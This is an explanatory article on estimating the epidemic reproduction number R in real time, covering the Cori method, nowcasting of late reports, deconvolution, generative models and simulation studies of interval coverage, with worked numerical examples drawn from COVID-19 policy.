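# Real-time reproduction number estimates in decisions about epidemic restrictions, and how well calibrated they are

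## What the reproduction number measures and how it informs decisions

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1, because each round of infections is larger than the one before it, and shrinks when R is below 1. Epidemiologists had used R for decades before the COVID-19 pandemic put it in the headlines. The British government published an estimate every week (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022, *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*). Governments in several countries consulted R before they imposed or lifted non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are measures, such as closing restaurants, meant to reduce spread without drugs or vaccines.

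Analysts cannot observe infections as they happen, so they infer R from case reports, hospital admissions or deaths, which lag infections by days or weeks. A government that uses R to decide whether to close or reopen schools is therefore relying on a somewhat outdated and uncertain estimate, and how much that matters depends on exactly what the estimate measures.

### Versions of R

The basic reproduction number, R0, applies to a population in which everyone is susceptible and people behave as usual. It describes the start of an epidemic. Later, some people are immune and many have changed their habits, so each infected person infects fewer others. Epidemiologists call the current value the effective reproduction number and often write it Rt.

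*Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic* (Fraser, 2007) describes two ways to define the "current" reproduction number. The instantaneous reproduction number is the average number of people that someone infected on a given day could expect to infect "should conditions remain unchanged". The case reproduction number is the average number that people infected that day actually infect, even if conditions change.

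Suppose a closure on Monday immediately cuts R from 1.6 to 0.8. The instantaneous reproduction number drops that day. The case reproduction number starts to fall before the closure, because people infected earlier can still be infectious after it. If people infected on the Saturday before have half of their infectiousness before the closure and half after it, their case reproduction number is 1.2. Nobody could have calculated that on Saturday, since it depends on what happened the following week. For this reason, Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, recommend the instantaneous number for real-time work and for studying the effect of measures. It is now the usual choice, and from here on R without a qualifier means the instantaneous number.

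### From R to the number of infections

How fast an epidemic grows depends on both R and the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. An R of 2 means that infections double with each generation, but a generation may last days or decades. The generation interval varies from one transmission to the next, so epidemiologists describe it by a distribution with mean T.

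The renewal equation ties R, the generation interval and the daily number of new infections together. In words: today's new infections equal R times the infections of earlier days, each day weighted by how much of a person's transmission happens that long after infection. In symbols, with I(t) for new infections on day t and g(k) for the share of transmission that occurs k days after infection:

I(t) = R(t) × [ g(1)·I(t−1) + g(2)·I(t−2) + g(3)·I(t−3) + … ]

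Suppose half of a disease's transmission happens three days after infection and half five days after. If 1,000 people caught it three days ago and 900 five days ago, the weighted sum is 950. If 1,045 people catch it today, R is 1,045 / 950 = 1.1. Because R is a ratio, under-reporting distorts it only when the share of infections found changes. If surveillance always finds one infection in ten, both numbers in the ratio are ten times too small and the error cancels.

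The growth rate, r, is the proportional change in new infections per day. If r = 0.02, infections grow by about 2% a day and double in ln 2 / r, or about 35 days. Analysts can estimate r from a smoothed curve of cases without knowing the generation interval. In *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out that smoothing is itself an assumption, and that R, unlike r, shows how much transmission a government has to prevent to make infections fall. That share is more than half when R = 2 and about 9% when R = 1.1.

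Converting one into the other takes a generation interval. When infections grow steadily at rate r, infections k days ago were smaller than today's by the factor e^(−rk). Put that into the renewal equation, cancel today's infections from both sides, and 1/R equals the average of e^(−rk) over the generation interval distribution. If that distribution is exponential, as in the simplest epidemic model, where people become infectious at once and recover at a constant rate, the average works out at 1/(1 + rT), and so

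R = 1 + rT.

If every generation interval has the same length T, the result is R = e^(rT) instead. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) showed that this formula gives the highest R compatible with a given growth rate and mean interval. The gap between the two formulas can be large. They give 2.9 and 6.8 for hepatitis C, with r = 0.096 per year and T = 20 years. For influenza in American cities in 1918, with r = 0.20 per day and T = 2.85 days, they give 1.57 and 1.77.

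The two formulas nearly agree when R is close to 1. With T = 4 days and growth of 2.5% a day, they give 1.100 and 1.105, and both give R = 1 exactly when r = 0. Gostic and colleagues likewise found that a wrong mean generation interval causes the least error when R is near 1. Most arguments about restrictions take place near this threshold, where these errors are less of a concern but estimates have a different problem.

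When R is near 1, an error of 0.1 can change whether an epidemic is expected to grow or shrink. If each generation of infections lasts four days, 28 days contain seven generations. Starting from 1,000 new infections a day, the daily figure after 28 days would be about 1,950 at R = 1.1 (1,000 × 1.1^7) and about 480 at R = 0.9, a fourfold difference. Around R = 2.5, an error of the same size would change only how fast the epidemic is expected to grow.

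On 26 August 2020, SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised the British government, estimated that R for the United Kingdom was between 0.9 and 1.1 (*Consensus Statement on COVID-19*, 2020). It put the daily growth rate between −2% and +1%. Compounded over 28 days, those rates give anything from a fall of a little over 40% to a rise of about a third. That is narrower than the R range would suggest, but it still includes both decline and growth. The group added that the national figure averaged over very different local situations and was only a guide to the general trend.

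### Why a decision based on R is a forecast

An infection appears in the data after the infected person develops symptoms, seeks a test and waits for the result, and a laboratory or clinic reports it. Those who become seriously ill appear again later, in hospital and death records. The table below gives typical times for COVID-19. The first two rows are based on figures in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026), and the other two on figures from Pellis and colleagues.

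| Event | Typical time since infection |
|---|---|
| First symptoms | about 5 days |
| Case report | about 10 days |
| Hospital admission | about 10 days |
| Death | about 3 weeks, plus time to register it |

These are averages, and individual delays vary widely. Some of last week's infections have already been recorded but most have not, so the latest counts are lower than they will eventually be. Statisticians call this shortfall right truncation, and it looks like a decline if it is not corrected. A nowcast estimates the present or very recent state of the epidemic and corrects for the reports still to come, but no correction can recover a change in transmission that has not yet affected the data. Pellis and colleagues say that a British model fitted to hospital data could not detect an event that had altered transmission within the last ten days.

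More delays follow once cases are reported. Analysts estimate R, usually averaging over several days or weeks to reduce noise. Officials discuss the estimate, ministers decide, a measure comes into force and people change their contacts. Infections respond only after that, and the change takes about another ten days to appear in case reports. The reporting delay occurs twice, so even if every other step were instantaneous, at least 20 days would separate the infections that prompted a decision from the first reports that reflect its effect. That is five generations if the generation interval is four days. In that time, daily infections grow by 61% if R is 1.1 and more than sevenfold if R is 1.5.

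An estimate of R describes the recent past, so using it to make a decision about the coming weeks requires assuming either that R will stay the same or that it will change by a known amount. Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026), in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, list whether things will get better or worse "in the next few weeks" among the questions R can help to answer. Answering that question requires a forecast, even when the answer is presented as a measurement.

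The assumption is least reliable when the decision itself changes the conditions. A government that estimates R at 0.8 under restrictions has learned that the epidemic shrinks while those restrictions are in place. Pellis and colleagues separate the effect of measures from that of immunity by using a control reproduction number, which includes only the measures. In their example, R0 is 4 and measures halve it to 2. If 60% of the population is immune, the actual R is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and infections fall. If the measures are then lifted, R rises to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and a new wave begins, even though the estimate of 0.8 was correct. The effect of partial reopening is even harder to predict. Pellis and colleagues call it conceptually flawed to treat the gap between R and 1 as an allowance to divide between reopening schools and reopening shops, because the effects of separate measures do not combine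 in any simple way.

### Trigger, advice and check

The most mechanical use of R is as a trigger, a preset value at which a government imposes, lifts or reviews a restriction. Switzerland and Italy wrote such values into their rules. A trigger is predictable and hard to manipulate, but it reduces an uncertain estimate to a yes or no, which discards most of the information in the estimate when R is near 1. R was used informally in this way in England in early June 2020, when a model put R in the North West at 1.01, with a 51% probability that it was above 1. Schools in Greater Manchester stayed closed, against national policy, with this estimate as the justification. Pellis and colleagues, some of whom worked on the model, argue that the decision should also have been based on growth rates, the prevalence of infection and, above all, hospital occupancy.

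More often, decision-makers have used R as advice, alongside other figures. They need the other figures because R doesn't measure the size of an epidemic. An R of 1 can mean a steady 10 infections a day or a steady 10,000. When R is used as advice, the estimate can be reported with its uncertainty. According to *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sorts current trends into categories by the probability that R is above 1, so an uncertain trend doesn't have to be classified as growth or decline.

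Governments and researchers have also used R to check whether a measure worked, by looking for a drop in R around the date the measure began. This check can wait for complete data, which removes part of the delay problem, but it depends on dating the drop correctly. If the method places the drop a week too early or too late, analysts may credit a closure with a decline that preceded it, or fail to credit it with one that it caused. Gostic and colleagues are particularly concerned about this kind of error. Pellis and colleagues prefer to use the growth rate to see whether a measure is having a visible effect, since it responds faster when the trend in the data changes.

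### Coverage and calibration

Estimates of R usually come with an interval, such as 0.9 to 1.1, and a stated confidence level, often 95%. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the values they are checked against. If an agency publishes 100 intervals at the 95% level and 70 contain their values, coverage is 70% and the intervals are too narrow. Calibration is a broader term for how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives an 80% probability of growth on 50 occasions, infections should turn out to have been growing on about 40 of them.

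Checking either property takes a long series of estimates. The 51% for North West England was compatible with both growth and decline, so later data for that case alone could not have proved it wrong. An interval also needs to be narrow enough to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1, because one from 0 to 5 would nearly always contain the right value but never help anyone decide about schools. When data are sparse or late, it may be impossible to achieve both this precision and accurate coverage.

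In August 2020 the Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* called the intervals reported for R up to then "too narrow", partly because infected people differ so much in how many others they infect. The committee behind it relied on expert judgement and did not count how often the intervals contained the true R. Such a count is hard to make because the true R of a real epidemic is never known. Milando and colleagues found in 2026 that the field still had no agreed measure for evaluating the estimates.

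Researchers can check estimates of R indirectly in three ways. They can test a method on a simulated epidemic, in which they set R themselves. They can compare the case numbers that an estimate implies with the cases that later occur. They can also compare a real-time estimate, made with only the data available at the time, with the consolidated estimate, which the same method gives for the same day once the data have settled. This last comparison can reveal errors caused by late and incomplete reports, but not errors that both estimates share. For example, if the assumed generation interval is too long, both estimates will usually be too far from 1, and the real-time estimate's uncertainty interval may contain the consolidated estimate but not the true value.

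## How a real-time estimate is calculated and why it lags

*Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* (Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) compared eight research groups that regularly published values of R for Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic. Four used variants of a method from *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (Cori, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013). Gostic and colleagues recommend the same method for real-time estimation. It needs only daily case counts and a distribution for the generation interval, and can be run in a spreadsheet.

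### The calculation

The renewal equation gives the number of new infections expected on a given day as R multiplied by a weighted sum of earlier infections, called the infection pressure. The actual count varies by chance, and the method assumes that it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. So if 100 infections are expected, the standard deviation is 10.

A single day's count is too noisy to give a useful estimate, so Cori and colleagues assume that R stays constant over a window of several days, usually seven, and assign the result to the last day. The estimate then depends on only two totals: S, the number of cases in the window, and L, the infection pressure summed over the same days. The probability of observing those counts is proportional to R^S × e^(−RL).

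The method is Bayesian, so it also needs a prior, a distribution for R before the analyst looks at the window. Cori and colleagues chose a gamma distribution with shape a = 1 and scale b = 5. Its mean and standard deviation are both 5, so it is compatible with almost any plausible R. A gamma prior is proportional to R^(a−1) × e^(−R/b). Multiplying it by the probability of the counts gives R^(a+S−1) × e^(−R(L+1/b)), which is another gamma distribution. The result, called the posterior, therefore has a closed form and takes no simulation to compute:

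mean = (a + S) / (1/b + L)

standard deviation = √(a + S) / (1/b + L)

Suppose a region records 700 cases in seven days and the summed infection pressure is 680. The mean estimate of R is 701 / 680.2, or about 1.03, and the standard deviation is √701 / 680.2, or about 0.04. The 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 1.11, and the probability that R is above 1 is 78%. The prior adds only one case and 0.2 units of infection pressure, so it has almost no influence on this estimate, but in a week with three cases and a pressure of 5, it would raise the estimate from 0.60 to 0.77.

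The estimate's standard deviation divided by its mean is 1/√(a + S), so its relative precision depends only on the number of cases in the window. According to the web appendix to *A New Framework and Software*, a ratio of 0.3 requires at least 11 cases and a ratio of 0.1 requires 99. The appendix recommends estimating R only after 12 cases have occurred and both a full window and an average interval between successive cases have passed. Meeting these conditions took about four weeks in the 1972 smallpox outbreak in Kosovo.

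The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's federal public health agency, used an even simpler version, dividing the cases in one four-day block by the cases in the previous block. This treats every generation interval as exactly four days long, which again matters little when R is near 1. In a simulated outbreak from the tutorial *Effective reproduction number estimation* (2020), where generation intervals ranged from one to seven days with a mean of four, the ratio was 2.75 when R was 2.5 and 0.95 when R was 0.95.

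### What the stated interval leaves out

The standard deviation of 0.04 covers only Poisson noise. Real case counts usually vary more than that, because a few people infect many others and because laboratories report in batches. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion. *EpiLPS* (Gressani, Wallinga and colleagues, 2022) replaces the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial one, whose variance is μ + μ²/ρ for a mean of μ. A smaller ρ means more overdispersion. With 100 cases a day and ρ = 10, the daily variance is 1,100 instead of 100. If the days vary independently, the standard deviation of R in the example rises from 0.04 to 0.13, and the interval widens to roughly 0.8 to 1.3, which makes it less informative.

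The generation interval is uncertain too. Analysts usually substitute the serial interval, the time between the onset of symptoms in one person and in the person they infect, because it is easier to observe. Cori and colleagues show that for diseases that spread only once symptoms have begun, the substitution is exact apart from a lag equal to the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms. COVID-19 spreads before symptoms, and its serial interval can be negative. EpiEstim, the software that accompanies the method, can average over many possible serial intervals. For influenza in Baltimore in 1918, this widened the uncertainty intervals around R but moved its median estimate by no more than 3%. Gostic and colleagues point out that if the assumed mean serial interval is wrong, allowing for uncertainty around it widens the uncertainty interval for R without bringing its centre closer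 to the true value.

### How the window delays the estimate

A trailing window makes the estimate lag even when every case is known immediately. For example, a closure might cut R from 1.6 to 0.8 in a day. If infection pressure is about the same every day, a seven-day estimate is the average of the seven daily values. On the first day of the closure, the estimate is (6 × 1.6 + 0.8) / 7, or 1.49. It is 1.03 on the fifth day and drops below 1 only on the sixth.

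Shorter windows make the estimates respond faster but also make them noisier. Cori and colleagues tried four window lengths on the Baltimore data. One-day windows gave estimates so erratic that it was hard to see any trend, while with four-week windows the estimate of R fell below 1 noticeably later. They chose one week as a compromise for that epidemic. Parag and Donnelly (2020), in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*, found that estimates are highly sensitive to this kind of choice and proposed using information theory to make it instead of a rule of thumb. Gressani and colleagues avoid windows by fitting a smooth curve to the case counts, with the degree of smoothing estimated from the data.

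Gostic and colleagues recommend dating each estimate to the midpoint of its window, which places changes in R more accurately. For a seven-day window ending on Sunday, the midpoint is Thursday, so the last three days have no estimate. Dating the estimate to Sunday instead fills the gap on the chart without changing the number or the week it describes.

### Missing reports and nowcasts

The calculation so far assumes that all 700 cases have been reported. If there were 100 cases on each of the seven days, but only 90% of the cases from two days ago, 70% of yesterday's and 40% of today's have been reported, the analyst sees 100, 100, 100, 100, 90, 70 and 40, a total of 600. With the infection pressure held at 680 for simplicity, the estimate falls from 1.03 to 601 / 680.2, or about 0.88. (In practice the missing cases would also lower the pressure slightly, so the estimate would fall somewhat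 less.) The 95% interval is now 0.81 to 0.96, and the calculated probability that R is above 1 is about one in a thousand. Right truncation therefore makes probable growth look like near-certain decline, and the interval doesn't reflect this error because it is calculated as if the 600 cases were a complete count.

A nowcast corrects recent case counts for late reports before the reproduction number is calculated. The analyst compares earlier versions of the data with the final ones to find what share of cases usually arrives within one day, two days and so on, then divides each recent count by the matching share. Here 90 / 0.9, 70 / 0.7 and 40 / 0.4 all give 100, and the estimate returns to 1.03.

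The corrected counts are less certain than complete ones because, even if the shares are exactly right, chance affects which cases have been reported so far. Forty reports at a 40% share imply 100 cases, with a standard deviation of about 12. For the whole window, the standard deviation is about 14 cases, or 0.02 in R. Combined with the Poisson noise, this raises the total standard deviation of R slightly, from 0.039 to 0.044.

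Errors in the reporting shares matter more. If the true shares were 80%, 60% and 30%, the same reports would imply about 760 cases and an R of 1.12. If they were 100%, 80% and 50%, R would be 0.97. An error of ten percentage points in the shares is enough to move the estimate across the threshold, and a larger epidemic reduces chance variation but not this error. The shares change as reporting delays change. In *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, Huisman, Scire and colleagues (2022) estimated Swiss delays separately for different periods, because better contact tracing shortened them and overburdened health offices lengthened them. Together with using symptom dates, this usually changed R only slightly, but by as much as 20% on some days. If laboratories fall behind because cases are rising fast, a nowcast based on last month's delays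 will be too low when an accurate estimate is especially important.

Published intervals have not always included both nowcast uncertainty and Poisson noise. Brockhaus and colleagues describe how RKI drew many possible versions of the completed case series, calculated R for each one and took its interval from the spread. This interval includes the nowcast uncertainty but not the Poisson noise. In the example, it would give a standard deviation of 0.02, about half of what the noise alone contributes. The Swiss Data Science Center published the interval from EpiEstim, which includes only the noise.

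Nowcasts can also use data other than earlier case reports. In *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*, Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combined a neural network with an epidemic model, using mobility and search data along with hospital figures or simulated card payments as inputs. When they put the nowcast counts into EpiEstim, the resulting R estimates closely followed those from the settled counts.

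How much the counts need correcting depends on how they are dated. The World Health Organization and Johns Hopkins University assigned German cases to the day they first appeared in their data, so they rarely had to revise them. RKI's counts by test date usually changed for the latest three to five days. Counts by symptom onset are closest to the time of infection but take the longest to become complete. Each day's count in a series that is never revised may mix infections from many different days.

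### Working back to the date of infection

The method of Cori and colleagues, applied directly to case reports, gives an estimate that lags by roughly the average delay from infection to report, which is about ten days for COVID-19. Averaging over a seven-day window adds another three days, so today's value describes transmission about 13 days ago. Huisman and colleagues note that the Austrian health agency used case reports directly, as if people were infected on the day their cases were confirmed. Its curve looked more up to date than the Swiss one only because it dated infections too late.

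Moving every report back by the average delay corrects the average timing of infections but does not remove the spread caused by variable delays. Suppose 1,000 people are infected on day 0, and 250 of them appear in the data after 8 days, 500 after 10 and 250 after 12. Moving the reports back by the average of 10 days gives 250 infections on day −2, 500 on day 0 and 250 on day 2, although all 1,000 happened on day 0.

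Another common approach looks more careful and does worse. For every reported case, the analyst draws a delay at random from the distribution and subtracts it. This adds a second layer of blur to the first:

| Day | Actual infections | Moved back by the average | Random delays subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | about 63 |
| −2 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 375 |
| 2 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
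| 4 | 0 | 0 | about 63 |

Subtracting random delays blurs the estimates, so a sudden fall in transmission looks like a gradual one that began before the real change. Gostic and colleagues found that this was the least accurate approach they compared, and that its errors grew as the delays became more variable. The errors were larger for deaths, which have long and variable delays, than for cases. The blurring also removes weekend dips, which may help explain the method's appeal.

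Deconvolution estimates the daily infections that, once spread out by the known delays, best reproduce the reports. A typical algorithm starts with a guess and calculates the reports it implies. It then raises the infections on days where the implied reports are too low, lowers them where they are too high, and repeats. In the example above, deconvolution could recover the 1,000 infections on day 0.

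Real reports contain noise, and deconvolution amplifies it. A drop in laboratory reports on a Sunday can become a sharp dip in estimated infections. The analyst therefore has to stop the algorithm before it fits every irregularity, and the result depends on the stopping point as well as the assumed delays. Huisman and colleagues, who produced the official Swiss estimates at ETH Zurich, smoothed the case counts first, then deconvolved them and passed the estimated infections to EpiEstim. They accepted that smoothing would slightly distort R during steep changes. They calculated their intervals by repeating the procedure on resampled data and combining the results with EpiEstim's own intervals. *estimateR*, a later software package, implements the same procedure but runs faster.

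Even after deconvolution, Huisman and colleagues' most recent estimate always lagged the latest case count by at least the median delay from infection to reporting, because fewer than half of later infections had been reported.

### Generative models

An analyst can also model the whole process forwards instead of working backwards from reports. This kind of generative model starts with a possible path for R, calculates the infections it would cause through the renewal equation, spreads those infections over the incubation period and the reporting delay, and compares the result with the actual reports. The software tries many thousands of paths and gives more weight to those that fit. EpiNow2, which the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine used for its published estimates, works this way. It assumes that counts follow a negative binomial distribution, and it was the only one of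 the eight systems in Brockhaus and colleagues' comparison to allow for uncertainty in the generation interval, the incubation period and the reporting delay.

The main advantage of a generative model is that it does everything in a single calculation, so uncertainty carries through automatically. An analyst who nowcasts first, deconvolves next and estimates R last has to carry the uncertainty from each step into the next by hand, and it often gets lost. Gostic and colleagues add that a generative model can use cases, hospital admissions and deaths together, since all three come from the same infections.

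The package epinowcast models the reporting process in more detail. It uses counts broken down by event date and report date to estimate the delays and the eventual counts jointly, and the delays can vary over time or by day of the week. An analyst can add a renewal equation to obtain R from the same model.

All these models need some assumption about how R changes from day to day, because many different paths of R would fit the reports. The version of EpiNow2 used for Germany assumed that changes in R were smooth and averaged zero. The data largely determine R for days with plenty of reports, but they barely do for the last week or two, so the estimate there continues the earlier path. This is how EpiNow2 can produce a value for today. Its uncertainty interval widens towards the present, but whether it widens enough depends on whether R keeps changing in the way the model assumes.

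*Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates and reporting delays* (Xu, He and Zhang, 2025) adds the same features to EpiFilter, a faster method that updates R each day from the previous day's value and the new count. The extended version allows for reporting delays and for overdispersion that changes over time, and it had smaller errors than the original on simulated data. When it accounts for delayed reports from earlier days, however, it treats its earlier estimates of R as exact, so this week's interval doesn't fully reflect the uncertainty about last week's R.

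### Why estimates for past days change

Brockhaus and colleagues trace revisions to two causes. One is that the input data change, usually upwards, as late reports arrive. Without a nowcast, or with one that corrects too little, the first estimate for a day tends to be too low and to rise over the following days. The error is larger when the window is shorter. In the example, the missing reports lowered a seven-day estimate from 1.03 to 0.88. With a one-day window, R would have been about 0.4, which is today's 40 reports divided by a pressure of about 97.

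The other cause is smoothing, which changes estimates even if past counts are never revised. When a model assumes that R moves gradually, Friday's cases contain information about Monday's R, so the estimate for Monday changes on Friday. Estimates from a model that continues R's recent path will be too low while R is rising and too high while it is falling, until later data correct them. They are least reliable around turning points, when governments are most likely to want them.

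A trailing window avoids the second kind of revision because the estimate for a given day never uses data from later days, but relying only on past data also makes the estimate lag. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany fitted its model to ten-day windows and averaged the results over seven days, so each published value drew on 16 days of data. Its estimates hardly changed afterwards, but each described a period centred about a week before its stated date, in addition to the delays in the data. Stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since a method that returned 1 every day would never need revising either.

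Analysts can also make published estimates more stable by leaving out the most recent days. Huisman and colleagues found in simulations that their last few estimates could fall outside the interval they later settled on, especially when R was rising. For the Swiss cantons, where policy depended directly on the estimates, they left out the four most recent days. This keeps officials from reacting to a value that will soon change, but it also delays news of a real increase by four days.

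### Detecting a resurgence when cases are few

Estimates of R would lag somewhat even with complete reports and a perfect model. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, studied how soon anyone could detect that R had risen above 1 if every case were counted immediately. They began with the Fisher information, a measure of how much information the data contain about an unknown quantity. For R it equals L / R, where L is the summed infection pressure. The inverse, R / L, is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have under the Poisson model. Estimates therefore become less precise as infection pressure falls or R rises, and an epidemic returning after a quiet period combines low infection pressure with a rising R.

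When infection pressure is low, cases must exceed it by a larger percentage before the gamma posterior gives a 95% probability that R is above 1. With a pressure of 680 over the week, this takes 723 cases, or 6% more than the pressure. With a pressure of 20, it takes 28 cases, or 40% more. Overdispersion would raise both thresholds.

To measure the delay, Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases and used EpiFilter to estimate R, first with only the data up to each day and then with data from the whole epidemic. They compared the dates on which the two versions first gave a 50% or a 95% probability that R had crossed 1. The real-time version showed rises above 1 about one mean generation interval late, and showed falls below 1 five to ten times faster. Reporting delays in real data add to this lag.

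How quickly a change in R can be detected depends on the number of cases rather than the direction of the change. Governments usually impose restrictions when cases are numerous, so a fall in R stands out clearly from the noise, while a resurgence typically starts when cases are few. A general rise in R during a large wave would be visible almost at once. The ratio of five to ten is therefore specific to the case numbers in these simulations and would be different for other epidemics, but any method that relies on case counts alone will detect changes more slowly when cases are few.

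When case numbers are low, travellers can also make up a large share of them and inflate the estimate of R. If 24 people test positive in a week with an infection pressure of 20, R seems to be about 1.2. If six of them were infected abroad, only 18 cases came from local transmission and R is about 0.9. Huisman and colleagues corrected for this in Switzerland by counting imported cases as possible sources of infection but not as results of local transmission. They had no figures for people infected in Switzerland but diagnosed elsewhere, so the corrected value was a lower bound.

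Averaging over groups hides a resurgence even when total cases are high. The overall R is an average of the groups' values, weighted by each group's share of the infection pressure. For example, if 900 infections are in a group with a constant R of 0.9 and 100 are in another with a constant R of 1.5, with no transmission between the two, the overall R is 0.96. Total infections fall from 1,000 to 960 and then 954 over the next two generations, before rising to about 994 in the third. By the fifth they are near 1,290, most of them in the second group. The same thing happens when a more infectious variant spreads while an older one declines.

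Ignoring groups can also distort the estimated timing of a decline. *Time-varying reproductive number estimation for practical application in structured populations* (Clancey and Lofgren, 2025) simulated an outbreak in a small university town and found that treating two separate populations as one made EpiEstim's R fall below 1 too early. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* (2026) argues that an overall R of 1 often doesn't indicate stability, because very different combinations of growing and shrinking groups can produce it. The paper proposes a different statistic, E, which is less likely to fall to 1 while some groups are growing. An earlier study, *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection*, tested E on COVID-19 data from six places where resurgences had started locally before spreading. Calculating E requires separate counts for each group, which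 are smaller and noisier than the total.

Parag and Donnelly conclude that better surveillance, for example of wastewater, would improve early detection more than better models of case counts, and that governments may have reason to act before the evidence is strong. Acting that early would cause some false alarms. Suppose that in the small epidemic above, with its weekly infection pressure of 20, the government acts whenever it sees at least 24 cases in a week. If R has risen to 1.4, it will act in the first week about 80% of the time, but if R is exactly 1, it will act needlessly in about one week in five. Waiting for 28 cases cuts the false alarms to about one week in twenty, but the government would then miss the rise in the first week nearly half the time.

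## Tests on simulated epidemics where the true value is known

The true R of a real epidemic remains unknown even after all case reports have arrived, so only simulations can show directly how often an estimator's intervals contain the true value. Researchers choose R for each day, simulate the resulting infections and case reports, and give the estimator only the reports.

### Three methods with perfect data

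Gostic and colleagues simulated an epidemic with an SEIR model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed (infected but not yet infectious), then infectious, then recovered. They set the basic reproduction number to 2.0, cut it to 0.8 to represent restrictions, and raised it to 1.15 to represent a partial reopening. The exposed and infectious stages each lasted four days on average, so the mean generation interval was eight days. They cut off the data at day 150, before the epidemic ended, to imitate real-time estimation. At first, they gave every estimator all infections on the day they happened.

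Under these conditions, the method of Cori and colleagues followed the true R closely, even through the abrupt changes. Its estimate for the day R reached its lowest point was the same whether the data ended that day or eight days later. The method's main weakness was at the start of the series, where the estimate of R is often too high because the infection pressure leaves out infections from before the first recorded day.

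Wallinga and Teunis's 2004 method estimates the case reproduction number instead. For each new case, it calculates how likely each earlier case is to have been the source, then adds up the infections attributed to each person. In the simulation, its estimates ran about eight days ahead of the instantaneous R because they depend on what happens after a person is infected. They were also too low near day 150 because recent cases had not yet caused most of their eventual infections. Extensions of the method can correct this underestimate. If analysts apply the method to dates of symptom onset without correcting for delays, its lead over the instantaneous R happens to offset much of the incubation period.

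The third method, from Bettencourt and Ribeiro (2008), infers R from the daily growth in infections. Its formula, R = 1 + rT, where r is the growth rate and T is the mean generation interval, assumes that generation intervals follow an exponential distribution. The simulated intervals varied less than an exponential distribution would, so the method underestimated R when R was well above 1.

The size of this error can be calculated from the growth rate. With two stages of four days each, steady growth at rate r corresponds to R = (1 + 4r)². An R of 2.0 therefore means r = 0.104, which the exponential formula converts to an R of 1 + 8 × 0.104, or 1.83. The table repeats the calculation for the other two values of R and shows the effect of using the right shape of generation interval with the wrong mean.

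| True R | Exponential interval, mean 8 days | Correct shape, mean 6 days | Correct shape, mean 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.72 | 2.30 |
| 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Gostic and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Estimates of R were too far from 1 when the assumed generation interval was too long, and too close to 1 when it was too short. None of the errors in the table moves the estimate across 1, but they would distort an estimate of how much a restriction had reduced transmission. Such errors can also develop during an epidemic, because contact tracing and isolation prevent transmission late in an infection and so shorten the generation interval.

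Gostic and colleagues advised against the Bettencourt–Ribeiro method in its existing form and recommended the method of Cori and colleagues, with several conditions. They said analysts should correct for missing reports or leave out the latest dates, choose the smoothing window by how well it predicts the next counts, and consider flagging estimates as unreliable for a few weeks after a change in testing. They also warned that their idealised tests overstated the accuracy possible with real data. Most of the tests used a one-day window on simulated data without chance variation. Real counts vary by chance and need smoothing, and the amount of smoothing strongly affects whether the intervals are right.

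### Fixed smoothing and overconfident intervals

EpiEstim assumes that R is constant within its window, so with a seven-day window its interval is centred on the past week's average even when R is changing. Suppose R has been falling by 0.02 a day and has just reached 1. The estimate would be about 1.06. With 70 cases in the week, the 95% interval is wide enough to contain the current value about 92% of the time. With 700 cases, coverage falls to about 68%, and with 7,000 it is below 1%. Coverage falls because extra cases narrow the interval without reducing the error from smoothing.

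In *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number*, Steyn and Parag (2025) measured this effect in three simulated epidemics. R followed a random walk in the first, a sine wave in the second and sudden steps in the third. They tested EpiEstim with its usual seven-day window and EpiFilter with its default setting for how much R can change in a day. EpiEstim's 95% intervals contained the true R 8.9% of the time on the sine wave and 74.4% of the time on the steps. EpiFilter's intervals contained it 81.1% of the time on the sine wave.

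Steyn and Parag then replaced the fixed window with a weighted average over every window length from 1 to 30 days. For each length, their program goes through the epidemic day by day, predicts the next day's cases from the data so far, and records the probability it had given to the number that occurred. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of that window length. With k for the length, the final distribution of R is

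P(R | cases) = sum over k of P(R | cases, k) × P(k | cases).

Windows that are too long or too short for the epidemic predict badly, so they get little weight. If several lengths predict about equally well, the final interval accounts for the differences between their estimates. This kind of averaging is called marginalisation, and Steyn and Parag also applied it to EpiFilter's setting.

Averaging raised EpiEstim's coverage from 8.9% to 81.1% on the sine wave and from 74.4% to 94.4% on the steps. With averaging, EpiFilter's coverage on the sine wave rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. These figures come from one run of each epidemic, but further simulations showed that averaging helped more when R changed faster. EpiEstim's coverage got worse as daily cases increased, with or without averaging, because the method still assumes a constant R within each window. EpiFilter's coverage with averaging was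 largely unaffected by the number of cases.

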